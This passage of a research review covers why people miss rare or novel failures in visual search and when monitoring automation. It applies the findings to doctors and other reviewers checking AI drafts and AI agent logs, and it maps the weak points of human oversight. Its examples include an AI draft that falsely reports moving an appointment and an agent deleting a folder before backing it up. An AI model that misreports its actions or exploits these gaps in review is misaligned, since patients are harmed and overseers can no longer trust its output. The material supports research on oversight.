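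Oddly, the people told to treat unrecognised items as dangerous were the most reluctant to raise the alarm. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues think that each group formed expectations about how common threats would be, and that those who had seen only safe items expected few. Combined training removed much of this bias and kept nearly all of the gain in sensitivity. The detection rate after combined training did not differ reliably from that of the threat-trained group.

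People who had sorted threats were tested on new examples from categories they had practised, whereas the targetless group had practised no threats at all. That makes the targetless group's 62% fairly impressive, although they already knew from ordinary life that guns and knives are not allowed on aircraft. They had also seen some of the test bags' safe items in training, but their d′ was still higher, at 1.34 against 0.81, when the researchers looked only at bags with at most one such item.

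The advantage looked smaller in a later experiment with a stronger comparison group. Sixteen people received an enhanced version of the training over two days, while another 16 spent the same time practising on whole bags with feedback. The enhanced-training group had a d′ of 1.62, compared with 1.37 for the practice group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the items in a bag overlapped little, the enhanced-training group detected 81% of threats and the practice group detected 74%. With heavy overlap, both groups detected fewer than half.

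A clinic could copy combined training by teaching doctors both what a sound draft consists of and how drafts are known to fail. The method is limited, though, because an improvised bomb usually looks different from a shoe or a phone, while a false statement such as "I have moved your appointment to Thursday" looks like an ordinary safe sentence. A doctor taught to recognise sound drafts by their appearance would be more likely to approve it, as the similarity models also predict. She would have to learn what makes a statement reliable, such as support from the record or the appointment book.

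### Why people miss rare targets

Unfamiliar targets tend to be rare as well, and rarity itself makes targets easier to miss. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, although they knew what they were looking for in both conditions. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have since found it in searches involving letters, road hazards, baggage and mammograms, and among medical professionals at work. Real prevalence is often below 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

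Wolfe and Van Wert explain the effect with two thresholds. In their model, a person examines the items in an image one at a time, gathering evidence about whether each is the target. If the evidence for an item passes the first threshold, she reports a target. Otherwise she moves on to another item, until she reaches the second threshold, for quitting, and answers that there is no target. When targets are rare, she demands more evidence before calling an item a target and gives up sooner.

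Suppose an image has 12 items, and someone who looks at all of them recognises the target 90% of the time. If she stops after nine items, there is a 75% chance that she has looked at the target, so her detection rate drops to 0.75 × 0.90, or about 68%. If she looks at all 12 but uses a stricter criterion for accepting an item as the target, her detection rate might drop to 80%. With both changes, it would be 60%. Forcing her to search for longer would correct the early stop but not the stricter criterion.

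Eye tracking can show why a person missed a target. If she never looked at it, she probably stopped searching too early, and if she looked at it and rejected it, her criterion for reporting a target was probably too strict. According to Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, eye-movement studies by Godwin and colleagues found that both kinds of miss were more common when targets were rare. A doctor reviewing AI drafts can miss an error in the same two ways. She may skim past the line that contains it, or she may read the line and decide that it isn't odd enough to check.

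Another proposed cause is habit. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people who answer "no target" hundreds of times press that button out of habit, even when they have seen the target. In their experiment, letting people correct the previous answer removed the effect. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that other researchers could not replicate this result. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, recorded how often the minds of 60 people wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They consider mind wandering the main cause. This need not conflict with the two-threshold model, since a person whose mind wanders may well stop searching early.

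People also differ a great deal in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students on searches in which a target was present in 10% or 50% of trials. Accuracy on the common targets correlated at 0.67 with accuracy on the rare ones, and students who took longer before answering "no target" were much more accurate on rare targets (a correlation of 0.79). Performance on common targets, visual working memory, vigilance, attentional control and introversion together accounted for more than half of the variation in performance on rare targets. Testing reviewers on common failures could therefore give an organisation some indication of how well they will catch rare ones. However, the rare targets in this study were of a known type, so the result may not hold for novel failures.

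### How feedback changes the effect

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons, drawn from 29 publications, between search at low target prevalence (1–30%) and search at medium prevalence (40–60%). The criterion for reporting a target was much stricter at low prevalence, by 1.80 on a scale in which 1 is roughly one standard deviation (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity hardly differed (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Larger gaps in prevalence were associated with larger shifts in the criterion. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

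The shift was about 0.97 larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, although the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues attribute this to the fact that, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was no target, which strengthens the expectation that the next image won't have one either. Without feedback, people have only their own answers to judge by, so if they keep answering "no", they may begin to doubt that they have the right idea of the target and become more willing to accept doubtful cases. In some classification tasks without feedback, people widen a category as its members become rarer, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. In search tasks, withholding feedback has usually only weakened or removed the effect.

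The direction of the criterion shift is among the best-supported findings in this literature, but its size is less certain. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, so the analysis provides little evidence about failures that occur once in thousands of outputs.

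Reviewers of AI outputs rarely learn whether their verdicts were right, so these results suggest that their criterion may shift less than that of laboratory participants. According to the memory models, however, a reviewer without feedback remembers the novel failures she misses as sound outputs. Feedback on every output might teach her to recognize a new type of failure, but hundreds of confirmations that nothing was wrong might also teach her to expect no failures. Giving feedback only on misses might avoid this, but it has its own drawback.

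Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancerous mass. After each block, the researchers falsely told each person in one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups. In another experiment, false feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses. In the last of their five experiments, stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses.

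### Probe trials and catch trials

If people miss targets because they expect few, researchers can add more. A probe trial or catch trial is an extra image with a known target, mixed in with the real ones, much like a seeded failure among AI outputs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarises earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues suggesting that not every extra target helps. People became better at finding a rare tool when another tool appeared often, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them detect a gun that appeared in 1%.

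In the first of four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T in displays of 12 items, where every other item was a slightly misshapen L. A T was present in 10% of the 250 real trials, and students got no feedback on these trials. In one block, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either together in the middle or scattered through the block as probes. Both arrangements raised the detection rate in the real trials, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

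The second experiment is the most relevant to novel failures. Its 160 participants looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the real trials. The researchers varied the share of probes that contained each letter, and a letter's detection rate tended to rise more when more of the probes contained it. The improvement was about 0.25 standard deviations for a letter in 20% of the probes and 0.82 for a letter in all of them. Detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the probes.

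People searched for longer when there were probes, taking about 2.82 seconds to answer "no target" instead of 2.67, but the extra time did not help them find the unprobed letter. The third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 people, suggests why. Early in each trial, people looked more at items that resembled the commonly probed letter, such as round shapes when the probes were mostly Os. With probes, they never looked at 12.5% of the targets, down from 17.8% without probes, but they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

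In the last experiment, Becker and colleagues removed the feedback from the probes for some of the 81 participants. The benefit for the commonly probed letter remained, so it seems to come mainly from a change in people's beliefs about how common that letter is. Feedback may have helped a little with the less commonly probed letter.

People knew they had to look for the unprobed letter, knew exactly what it looked like, and saw it as often as the other letter in the real trials. If probes don't help people find even a known target that the probes leave out, there is little reason to expect them to help with a type of failure nobody has described. A clinic that seeds its drafts with wrong doses might make its doctors better at finding wrong doses but no better at finding invented appointments. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied probes from one broad category, such as weapons,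 would help people find other members of that category.

Chen and Howe had reached a more negative conclusion ten years earlier, but from a different comparison. Mammograms in the Australian state of Victoria go through double screening, in which two radiologists read each one and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe proposed having one person read each image and using the time saved for catch trials, so that the workload stayed the same. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Observers knew about the catch trials and received feedback on them. Reviewers then checked the images that observers had flagged.

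In the first experiment, which used letters as targets, the new procedure probably raised both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but the evidence that it improved sensitivity was weak (odds of about 3 to 1). The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like real tumours. The detection rate probably rose here too, but the false-alarm rate almost tripled, to around 20%, and sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Both experiments were small, with seven pairs of observers doing double screening, and nearly all the participants were students.

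The results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons and used different targets. Becker and colleagues compared probes with no probes, while Chen and Howe compared catch trials with a second observer. Someone looking straight at a clear letter will seldom mistake an L for a T, so expecting more Ts adds few false alarms. A blurred disc in a noisy image is easy to confuse with the background, so a person who expects more discs will see more that aren't there. Many judgments about AI outputs are more like finding the disc, such as deciding whether a draft's advice to "drink more water" is too casual for a dizzy patient.

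It is also unclear whether double screening is a strong alternative. Chen and Howe, like Becker and colleagues, cite experiments that Wolfe's group published in 2007 as evidence that a second searcher does not cure the low-prevalence effect, because the two searchers tend to miss the same targets. Kunar and colleagues cite the same experiments, along with their own later work, as evidence that a second searcher does reduce the effect. For novel failures, the benefit would depend largely on whether the second reviewer has a different history from the first. Two doctors from the same clinic, trained on the same examples, could easily miss the same failures.

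### Separating novelty from rarity

A common type of failure usually doesn't stay novel for long. If it occurs in one output in 100, a reviewer who has read 1,000 outputs has almost certainly met it. If it occurs in one in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that she hasn't. The failures that are still novel to her will therefore be mostly rare ones, apart from those that a software update has just introduced and those she keeps reading without recognising. Records from a working clinic would show doctors missing more novel failures than familiar ones even if novelty itself had no effect.

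A high overall failure rate may not help reviewers much in detecting rare types of failure. Becker and colleagues note that, in studies with two kinds of target at different frequencies, people's detection rate for each kind tracked that kind's own frequency. A doctor who finds a missing follow-up question in every fifth draft may still search for invented appointments as people search for a very rare target. If she in effect applies a stricter cut-off to rare types of failure, part of the gap between 80% and 20% in the worked example would come from her criterion after all.

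McCarley and colleagues' experiment separates unfamiliarity from rarity. The new knives were as common as the old ones, so rarity can't explain the four-point drop. But the session with new knives included 60 targets, which gave people time to get used to them. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues made some categories of threat rarer than others and found that people were less likely to detect the rarer ones. However, those categories had also been rarer in threat training, and grenades may be harder to spot than scissors regardless of how common they are.

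A cleaner design would have to deal with the fact that a novel type cannot be common in the reviewer's own experience. Until she first recognises it, its frequency for her is zero. The right comparison is a type that she has learned about but has not met since. Three groups of reviewers would be enough:

| Group | In training | Earlier in the session | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and frequent | Learns type A | Type A appears in 5% of outputs | One failure of type A |
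| Familiar and rare | Learns type A | Type A does not appear | One failure of type A |
| Novel | Learns type B instead | Type A does not appear | One failure of type A |

The difference between the top two groups measures the effect of rarity, and the difference between the bottom two measures the effect of novelty. The experimenter would add other failures so that every group saw the same total number. The experimenter would also swap the types between reviewers, in case type A is harder to see than type B. Only the first encounter with a type could count, because the type may no longer be novel after that.

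This last condition means the experiment needs many reviewers, because each contributes only one hit or miss per novel type. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates of 80% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 80 reviewers in each group. Testing each reviewer on several novel types would reduce that number, but anyone who catches the first may start to look for others. The experiment would also need sound outputs with unusual content, to test whether reviewers who catch the novel failure recognise that something is wrong or merely flag whatever is strange.

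### From images to text, code and action logs

Results do not always carry over from one kind of image to another. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019) gave 128 students and 112 airport screeners a letter search and an X-ray inspection task, along with tests of visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed. The two search tasks drew on some of the same abilities, but the overlap was small. The professionals did better than the students on the X-ray images. This is a reason for particular caution in generalizing from Becker and colleagues' results with letters, because letters are very different from X-ray images of luggage and even more different from drafted messages.

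In all these experiments, the target was an object in a particular place, so a searcher who looked there and knew what a knife looks like had the information needed to identify it. Failures in text are often mismatches between a sentence and something outside it. A doctor who reads "5 mg" can't tell that the correct dose is 2.5 mg without checking the record. An omission has no location in the text. In code, one function may return a distance in metres while another, 300 lines away, expects feet, and each is correct when read alone. An AI agent could delete a folder and then make the backup, and each action would look routine in the log even though the order is wrong.

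People in the knife experiment also spent only a few seconds on each bag, whereas a reviewer may spend minutes on a draft or an hour on a log. Stopping early could matter more when the material is long. For example, if a log of 2,000 entries contains one bad action, a reviewer who reads 500 entries at random has only a 25% chance of seeing it, no matter how good they are at recognising bad actions.

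The shift in the criterion is the finding most likely to apply to reviewing AI outputs, because it does not depend on pictures. Caruso and colleagues mention early experiments in which people watched or listened for an unusual signal, and the frequency of signals changed only the criterion in those experiments too. The phishing experiments had much the same result with emails.

The results on probes are harder to apply to text. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the probes worked by drawing people's eyes towards certain shapes, and a page of text has few shapes to look for. But a probe can direct a reader's attention in a similar way. A doctor who has just failed a test on wrong doses may go straight to the numbers in the next draft and read the sentence about Thursday less carefully than before.

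## Monitoring experiments in which a machine fails for the first time or in a new way

Unlike people in the visual-search experiments, a reviewer of AI outputs has a machine to rely on, and most of what she has seen from it was sound. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, reproduce this situation by letting people get used to an automated system and then making it fail. Most of these experiments used simple aids in simulated cockpits, control rooms and spacecraft, so applying their results to reviewers of AI outputs takes some inference. The later experiments on model updates are closer to AI review because participants judged suggestions from a real or simulated AI system.

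In several of the experiments, the researchers told participants that the system could fail and urged them to check it, so its first failure was not necessarily novel to them. People would probably miss failures more often if nobody had mentioned that kind of failure.

### Monitoring while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a constant detection rate were much worse at catching its failures than people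 whose routine had a changing one. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect automation-induced complacency. The term now covers any failure to monitor or check a machine enough because one relies on it. The result with a single task suggests that complacency has more to do with how people divide their attention than with their character. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Handing control back to the operator now and then can prevent it, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*.

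The routine in the 1993 experiment failed repeatedly, whereas Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used a single failure. People caught it less often when automation did the monitoring and they had other tasks to perform, and when it happened late in a session rather than early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also tested whether people would notice a single failure, over three sessions of simulated flight. Monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable, as people gained experience with it and as the displays became more demanding to watch.

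Drivers can also respond late when a reliable system fails for the first time. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a system that had worked reliably over repeated drives failed at the end of the last one. Nineteen of 22 drivers intervened only after passing a speed-limit sign at more than the permitted speed. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit an obstacle. We can't tell from these figures how drivers with less exposure to the system would have reacted.

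A doctor who reviews drafts between patients, with the phone ringing, is in a situation similar to the multi-task condition. An experiment in which reviewers work in a quiet room with no other tasks would probably overestimate how many failures the doctor catches at work.

### Omission and commission errors

People using an automated aid make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out, and a commission error when they follow the aid's advice even though it is wrong. Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" for the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information, which leads to both kinds of error.

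In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students flying simulated aircraft. Over eight flights, the students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong or miss events but that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

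| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid had higher total accuracy than students without it, but they missed about 14 times as many of the events the aid failed to announce. Measuring only total accuracy would hide those extra misses. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

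Students with the aid estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. People can therefore rely on a machine that they believe is wrong fairly often, and telling reviewers that an AI system makes mistakes may do little to change how they check it.

A doctor makes a commission error when she sends the draft with the invented appointment. If the clinic used software to flag urgent messages, she would make an omission error by leaving a message about chest pain until the evening because the software had not flagged it. Experiments on omission errors therefore apply less to her reading of drafts than to any tool that decides which drafts she reads carefully.

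### Looking but not seeing

A group in Berlin studied commission errors with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid displays a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. The operator can accept it or first check it against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and then appears for ten seconds, so the researchers know which ones the operator opened. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that checking most diagnoses takes two to four readings, and that between 21% and 75% of participants in two earlier experiments accepted a wrong diagnosis.

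This task is more like reviewing AI outputs than watching gauges is. A person decides whether to accept the aid's claim and can check the evidence for or against it with a few clicks, while two smaller tasks also take up her time.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) trained 88 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand and admitted only those who passed a test to the experiment. They told the students that the automated diagnostic aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always check it. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. The aid then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses, depending on the group, before a final wrong one.

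| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had not seen the aid fail before its final failure were about four times as likely to accept that failure as students who had. After an early failure, students' reported trust in the aid fell sharply and took around 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the rest, and the difference lasted the whole session. Asking reviewers how much they trust an AI system may therefore be a poor way to find out how carefully they check it.

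Reichenbach and colleagues then examined the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed, which is complacency in the ordinary sense. The other five had opened them all. One of these five could report readings that contradicted the aid but had followed it anyway. The other four could not correctly recall what they had just looked at, and three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar trouble recalling the readings.

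The result comes from only four people, who answered after making their decision. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may remember the readings as agreeing with it, even if she noticed something odd at the time. But the result fits the eye-tracking experiments, in which people looked straight at a knife in a bag and failed to recognise it. It also casts doubt on the common practice of supervising reviewers by logging what they open. Clinic software can log that a doctor opened the patient's record before approving a dose, but not whether she compared the dose with the record.

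### Whether one failure prepares people for another

Both wrong diagnoses in that experiment were failures of the same function, so the experiment didn't test whether meeting one kind of failure helps people catch another. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) had addressed this question with an earlier version of the simulation. Its diagnostic aid had two functions, raising an alarm when something broke and diagnosing the fault. The researchers warned all 24 students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also raised no alarm during two of the ten faults in training. Its diagnoses in training were always correct.

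The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. Bahner and colleagues analysed data from 23 students, after excluding one who had not followed instructions.

| Measure | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
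| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Experiencing missed alarms before the test made people much better at catching one. The group without that experience apparently caught up after a single missed alarm during the test. But neither group checked diagnoses more thoroughly than the other, and most people in both accepted the wrong diagnosis. By contrast, in an experiment that Manzey, Bahner and Hueper published in 2006, people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but they checked the system no more often when there was no alarm.

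The figure for wrong diagnoses is weaker evidence than it appears, because both groups had been through two missed alarms by the time the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, so their histories no longer differed much. The figure for readings opened is a better test because it comes from the first nine faults, when only one group had seen the aid fail. It also shows no carry-over from alarms to diagnoses, but with only 23 people in the experiment, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

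Bahner and colleagues see some benefit in distrusting only the function that failed, because a person who does so spends her effort where it is needed. They regard such discrimination as a condition of appropriate trust. They also note that an earlier study by Muir and Moray found the opposite, with distrust spreading from one function of a system to others. Bahner and colleagues advise letting trainees experience failures of every function, but trainers can do this only for failures that somebody has thought of.

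If the result carries over to AI outputs, a doctor who has caught several wrong doses in drafts will check doses more carefully but won't start checking whether the actions reported in the drafts were carried out. Becker and colleagues' probe trials also suggested this, since probes with one letter did not help people find another letter.

The review of complacency and bias states that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Taken literally, this is consistent with the Berlin experiments, in which a few people accepted the wrong diagnosis even after an earlier failure. As practical guidance it seems too pessimistic, because a drop from 20% to 5% is worth having. However, the drop has only appeared for a kind of failure that people had already encountered.

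Training can also make people keep relying on a source of information after it has failed. In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2005), 181 students ran a simulated juice factory, mixing liquids from two tanks without letting the mixture overheat. Two displays showed the same temperatures, one with colours and the other with gauges. Each student practised with only one display. The researchers then explained the other and told students to switch to it if the first gave them trouble. For some students, one display got stuck showing cool temperatures halfway through each of three rounds.

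| Practised with | Display that failed | Succeeded in round 1 | Succeeded in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 6% | 36% |
| Colours | Gauges | 60% | 70% |
| Gauges | Gauges | 23% | 50% |
| Gauges | Colours | 70% | 70% |

Students whose practised display failed could see that something was wrong, because the two displays disagreed and adding supposedly cool juice made the mixture hotter. Few switched to the other display in time. Youmans and Ohlsson conclude that people changed how they made decisions instead of looking at a different source of information, as they should have. A doctor who has learned that bad drafts tend to be long and rambling could make the same mistake. If the bad drafts become short and confident after an update, she may adjust her idea of "too long" instead of checking the patient's record.

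### Aids that point to the failure

Some review tools highlight passages that a reviewer ought to check. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested a similar arrangement with 192 people in simulated air traffic control, where two aircraft are in conflict if they will pass too close to each other. One kind of automation highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left people to resolve the conflicts, while another kind resolved conflicts for them. Each person had one or both, and the automation failed exactly once. The table compares how many people missed the failure with how many missed it when they had only the automation that resolved conflicts.

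| Automation provided | What failed | Change in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving | −8 points |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | +15 points |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | +42 points |

When the highlighting worked, it helped, and people also detected the failure to resolve a conflict 23.6 seconds sooner. When the highlighting failed too, people did worse than those who had never had it. Bowden and colleagues think they had come to rely on it to direct their attention. The benefit was much smaller than either harm. If the four groups were equal in size, a difference of eight percentage points is about four people.

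The rows in which the highlighting fails are the ones relevant to novel failures. Developers would design a tool for highlighting suspect sentences to catch the failures they know about, so it would probably leave the invented appointment unmarked. A doctor who has learned to read the marked sentences closely and skim the rest would be more likely to miss the error than a doctor without the tool. Nobody in the experiment reviewed text, but the mechanism Bowden and colleagues propose doesn't depend on radar screens.

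It is less clear whether people catch more failures when the machine does less of the work. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people with less automation were faster to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were more likely to be misled by a wrong aid if it recommended an action than if it only described the icing. But when they compared three versions of the spacecraft aid with 56 students, complacency and automation bias appeared whether the aid only diagnosed faults, also recommended repairs or carried the repairs out. An organisation therefore can't count on reviewers catching more failures if the AI suggests edits instead of whole drafts.

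### Updates that move the errors

A machine that has failed in one way for months may start to fail in another after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now accept those errors because she still trusts the system on these patients.

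In one experiment, players of a game decided whether each of a series of objects was defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. A player could accept the advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a guaranteed correct answer and neither gain nor lose money. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as being wrong about every blue square. A player who always accepted the advice would break even on average, so players could expect to make money only by learning the pattern.

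After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for three groups. In one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. In another, the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, for example only those on small blue squares. In the third, Marvin started making errors on objects it had previously got right. Players in this third group earned less than players whose Marvin was never updated, although the updated Marvin was more accurate. Players whose update introduced no new errors earned more.

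An update that raises the machine's accuracy by five points can cut a player's earnings per 100 objects from $3.20 to $0.20. Before the update, a player who knows the pattern accepts the advice on 80 of the 100 objects and earns 80 × $0.04, or $3.20. Suppose all 15 errors after the update fall among those 80 objects, and she keeps accepting the advice on them. The advice is now right on only 65 of the 80, so she earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16, or $0.20.

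Players recovered as they learned the new pattern, because the game showed them the result after every object. A doctor whose patients seldom report back gets much less feedback, and if nobody corrects her, she could keep making the same mistakes indefinitely.

To measure how far an update disturbs what people have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

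They then trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new versions were better at ranking cases by risk, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a bigger change than most updates, so a typical update may cause less disruption.

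A high score can be misleading too. Bansal and colleagues state that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but their formula can give a high score in that case. Suppose that in the hospital example the new system is wrong on two in every 100 patients, and the old system was right on both. The old system was right on 95 patients and both systems are right on 93, so compatibility is 93 ÷ 95, or 0.98, even though every error is new to the doctor. The share of the new system's errors that the old one did not make, which here is 100%, would be more useful to a reviewer.

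Bansal and colleagues also propose a remedy for developers. During training, they add a penalty for being wrong on cases that the old model got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

Increasing λ reduces new errors but eventually lowers accuracy. In the tests, developers could often gain a good deal of compatibility with little loss of accuracy. This method reduces the number of novel failures instead of relying on reviewers to find them. It works for models that choose between fixed answers, but it would be harder to apply to drafted letters because a letter can be wrong in many ways at once.

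That research was on small models in 2019. Providers now replace large models often, sometimes without telling users. In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023; final version 2025), Mohanty, Lim and Luther tested whether people can tell when a model has been replaced. They asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs with the help of facial recognition. In each of eight trials, the system used one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021, and people had to say whether it was the same model as in the previous trial.

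They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of answers when the model had changed and in 62% when it had not. These hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about −0.1. They suggest that people tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed. This is a simpler explanation than that of Mohanty and colleagues, who describe people as better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing had changed.

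People could have told the models apart by the number of possible matches, which averaged 378 for the old model and 20 for the new one. The screen showed the counts for both trials side by side, but people mostly ignored them and judged by how accurate each model had seemed. This is understandable, because the photograph usually changed from one trial to the next, which also changes the results, and the new model was an improvement, so they were not looking for a failure. Even so, the experiment asked them directly after each trial about a change of model, whereas nobody asks a doctor that question when she opens her messages after a silent update.

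### Inputs unlike the ones people practised on

A model's errors can also change when its inputs change, even if the model stays the same. Researchers call this change in inputs covariate shift. For example, a drafting system tuned on messages from adults may do badly when parents start writing about their babies. Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on machine-learning models under covariate shift. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), by Liu, Lai and Tan, examined decisions about inputs that differ from the model's training data.

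An unfamiliar input might make a reviewer suspicious because the case looks strange. But if the case is as unfamiliar to her as to the AI, she might doubt her own judgment and rely on the AI more. The exemplar model doesn't settle which reaction to expect, because when an output resembles nothing she remembers, its prediction defaults to the failure rate she has seen in the past.

Experiments on shifted inputs need to separate the reviewer's detection rate from the model's error rate. Suppose an AI drafts replies to patients' messages and a doctor checks them. The AI is wrong on 5% of messages from adults and 30% of messages about babies, and the doctor catches half of the errors in both groups. She lets through 2.5 wrong drafts per 100 messages from adults and 15 per 100 messages about babies. Six times as many errors reach patients, although she is no worse at catching them. A study that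 reports only how often the final decision was right would show a steep decline, and readers could easily blame the reviewer for it.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes a set of stress tests for people working with AI. For tasks in art and dermatology, it uses performance on five cases with misleading advice to define how well people cope with a failing AI, and scores the 19 cases with correct advice separately. Separate scores would make it possible to compare people's resistance to bad advice on familiar and unfamiliar inputs without the change in the AI's accuracy affecting the result.

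### One first failure per person

Each participant can supply only one first failure, so the estimates are rough. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 80% of students overlooked the first missed alarm, but that was about eight people in a group of ten, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, nine of 44 students (20%) accepted a first wrong diagnosis, with an interval of 11% to 34%. Estimating a miss rate of 20% to within five percentage points would require about 250 people for a single kind of failure in a single setting. Skitka got more data from fewer people by using six failures of each kind, but at most one of those six was a first failure.

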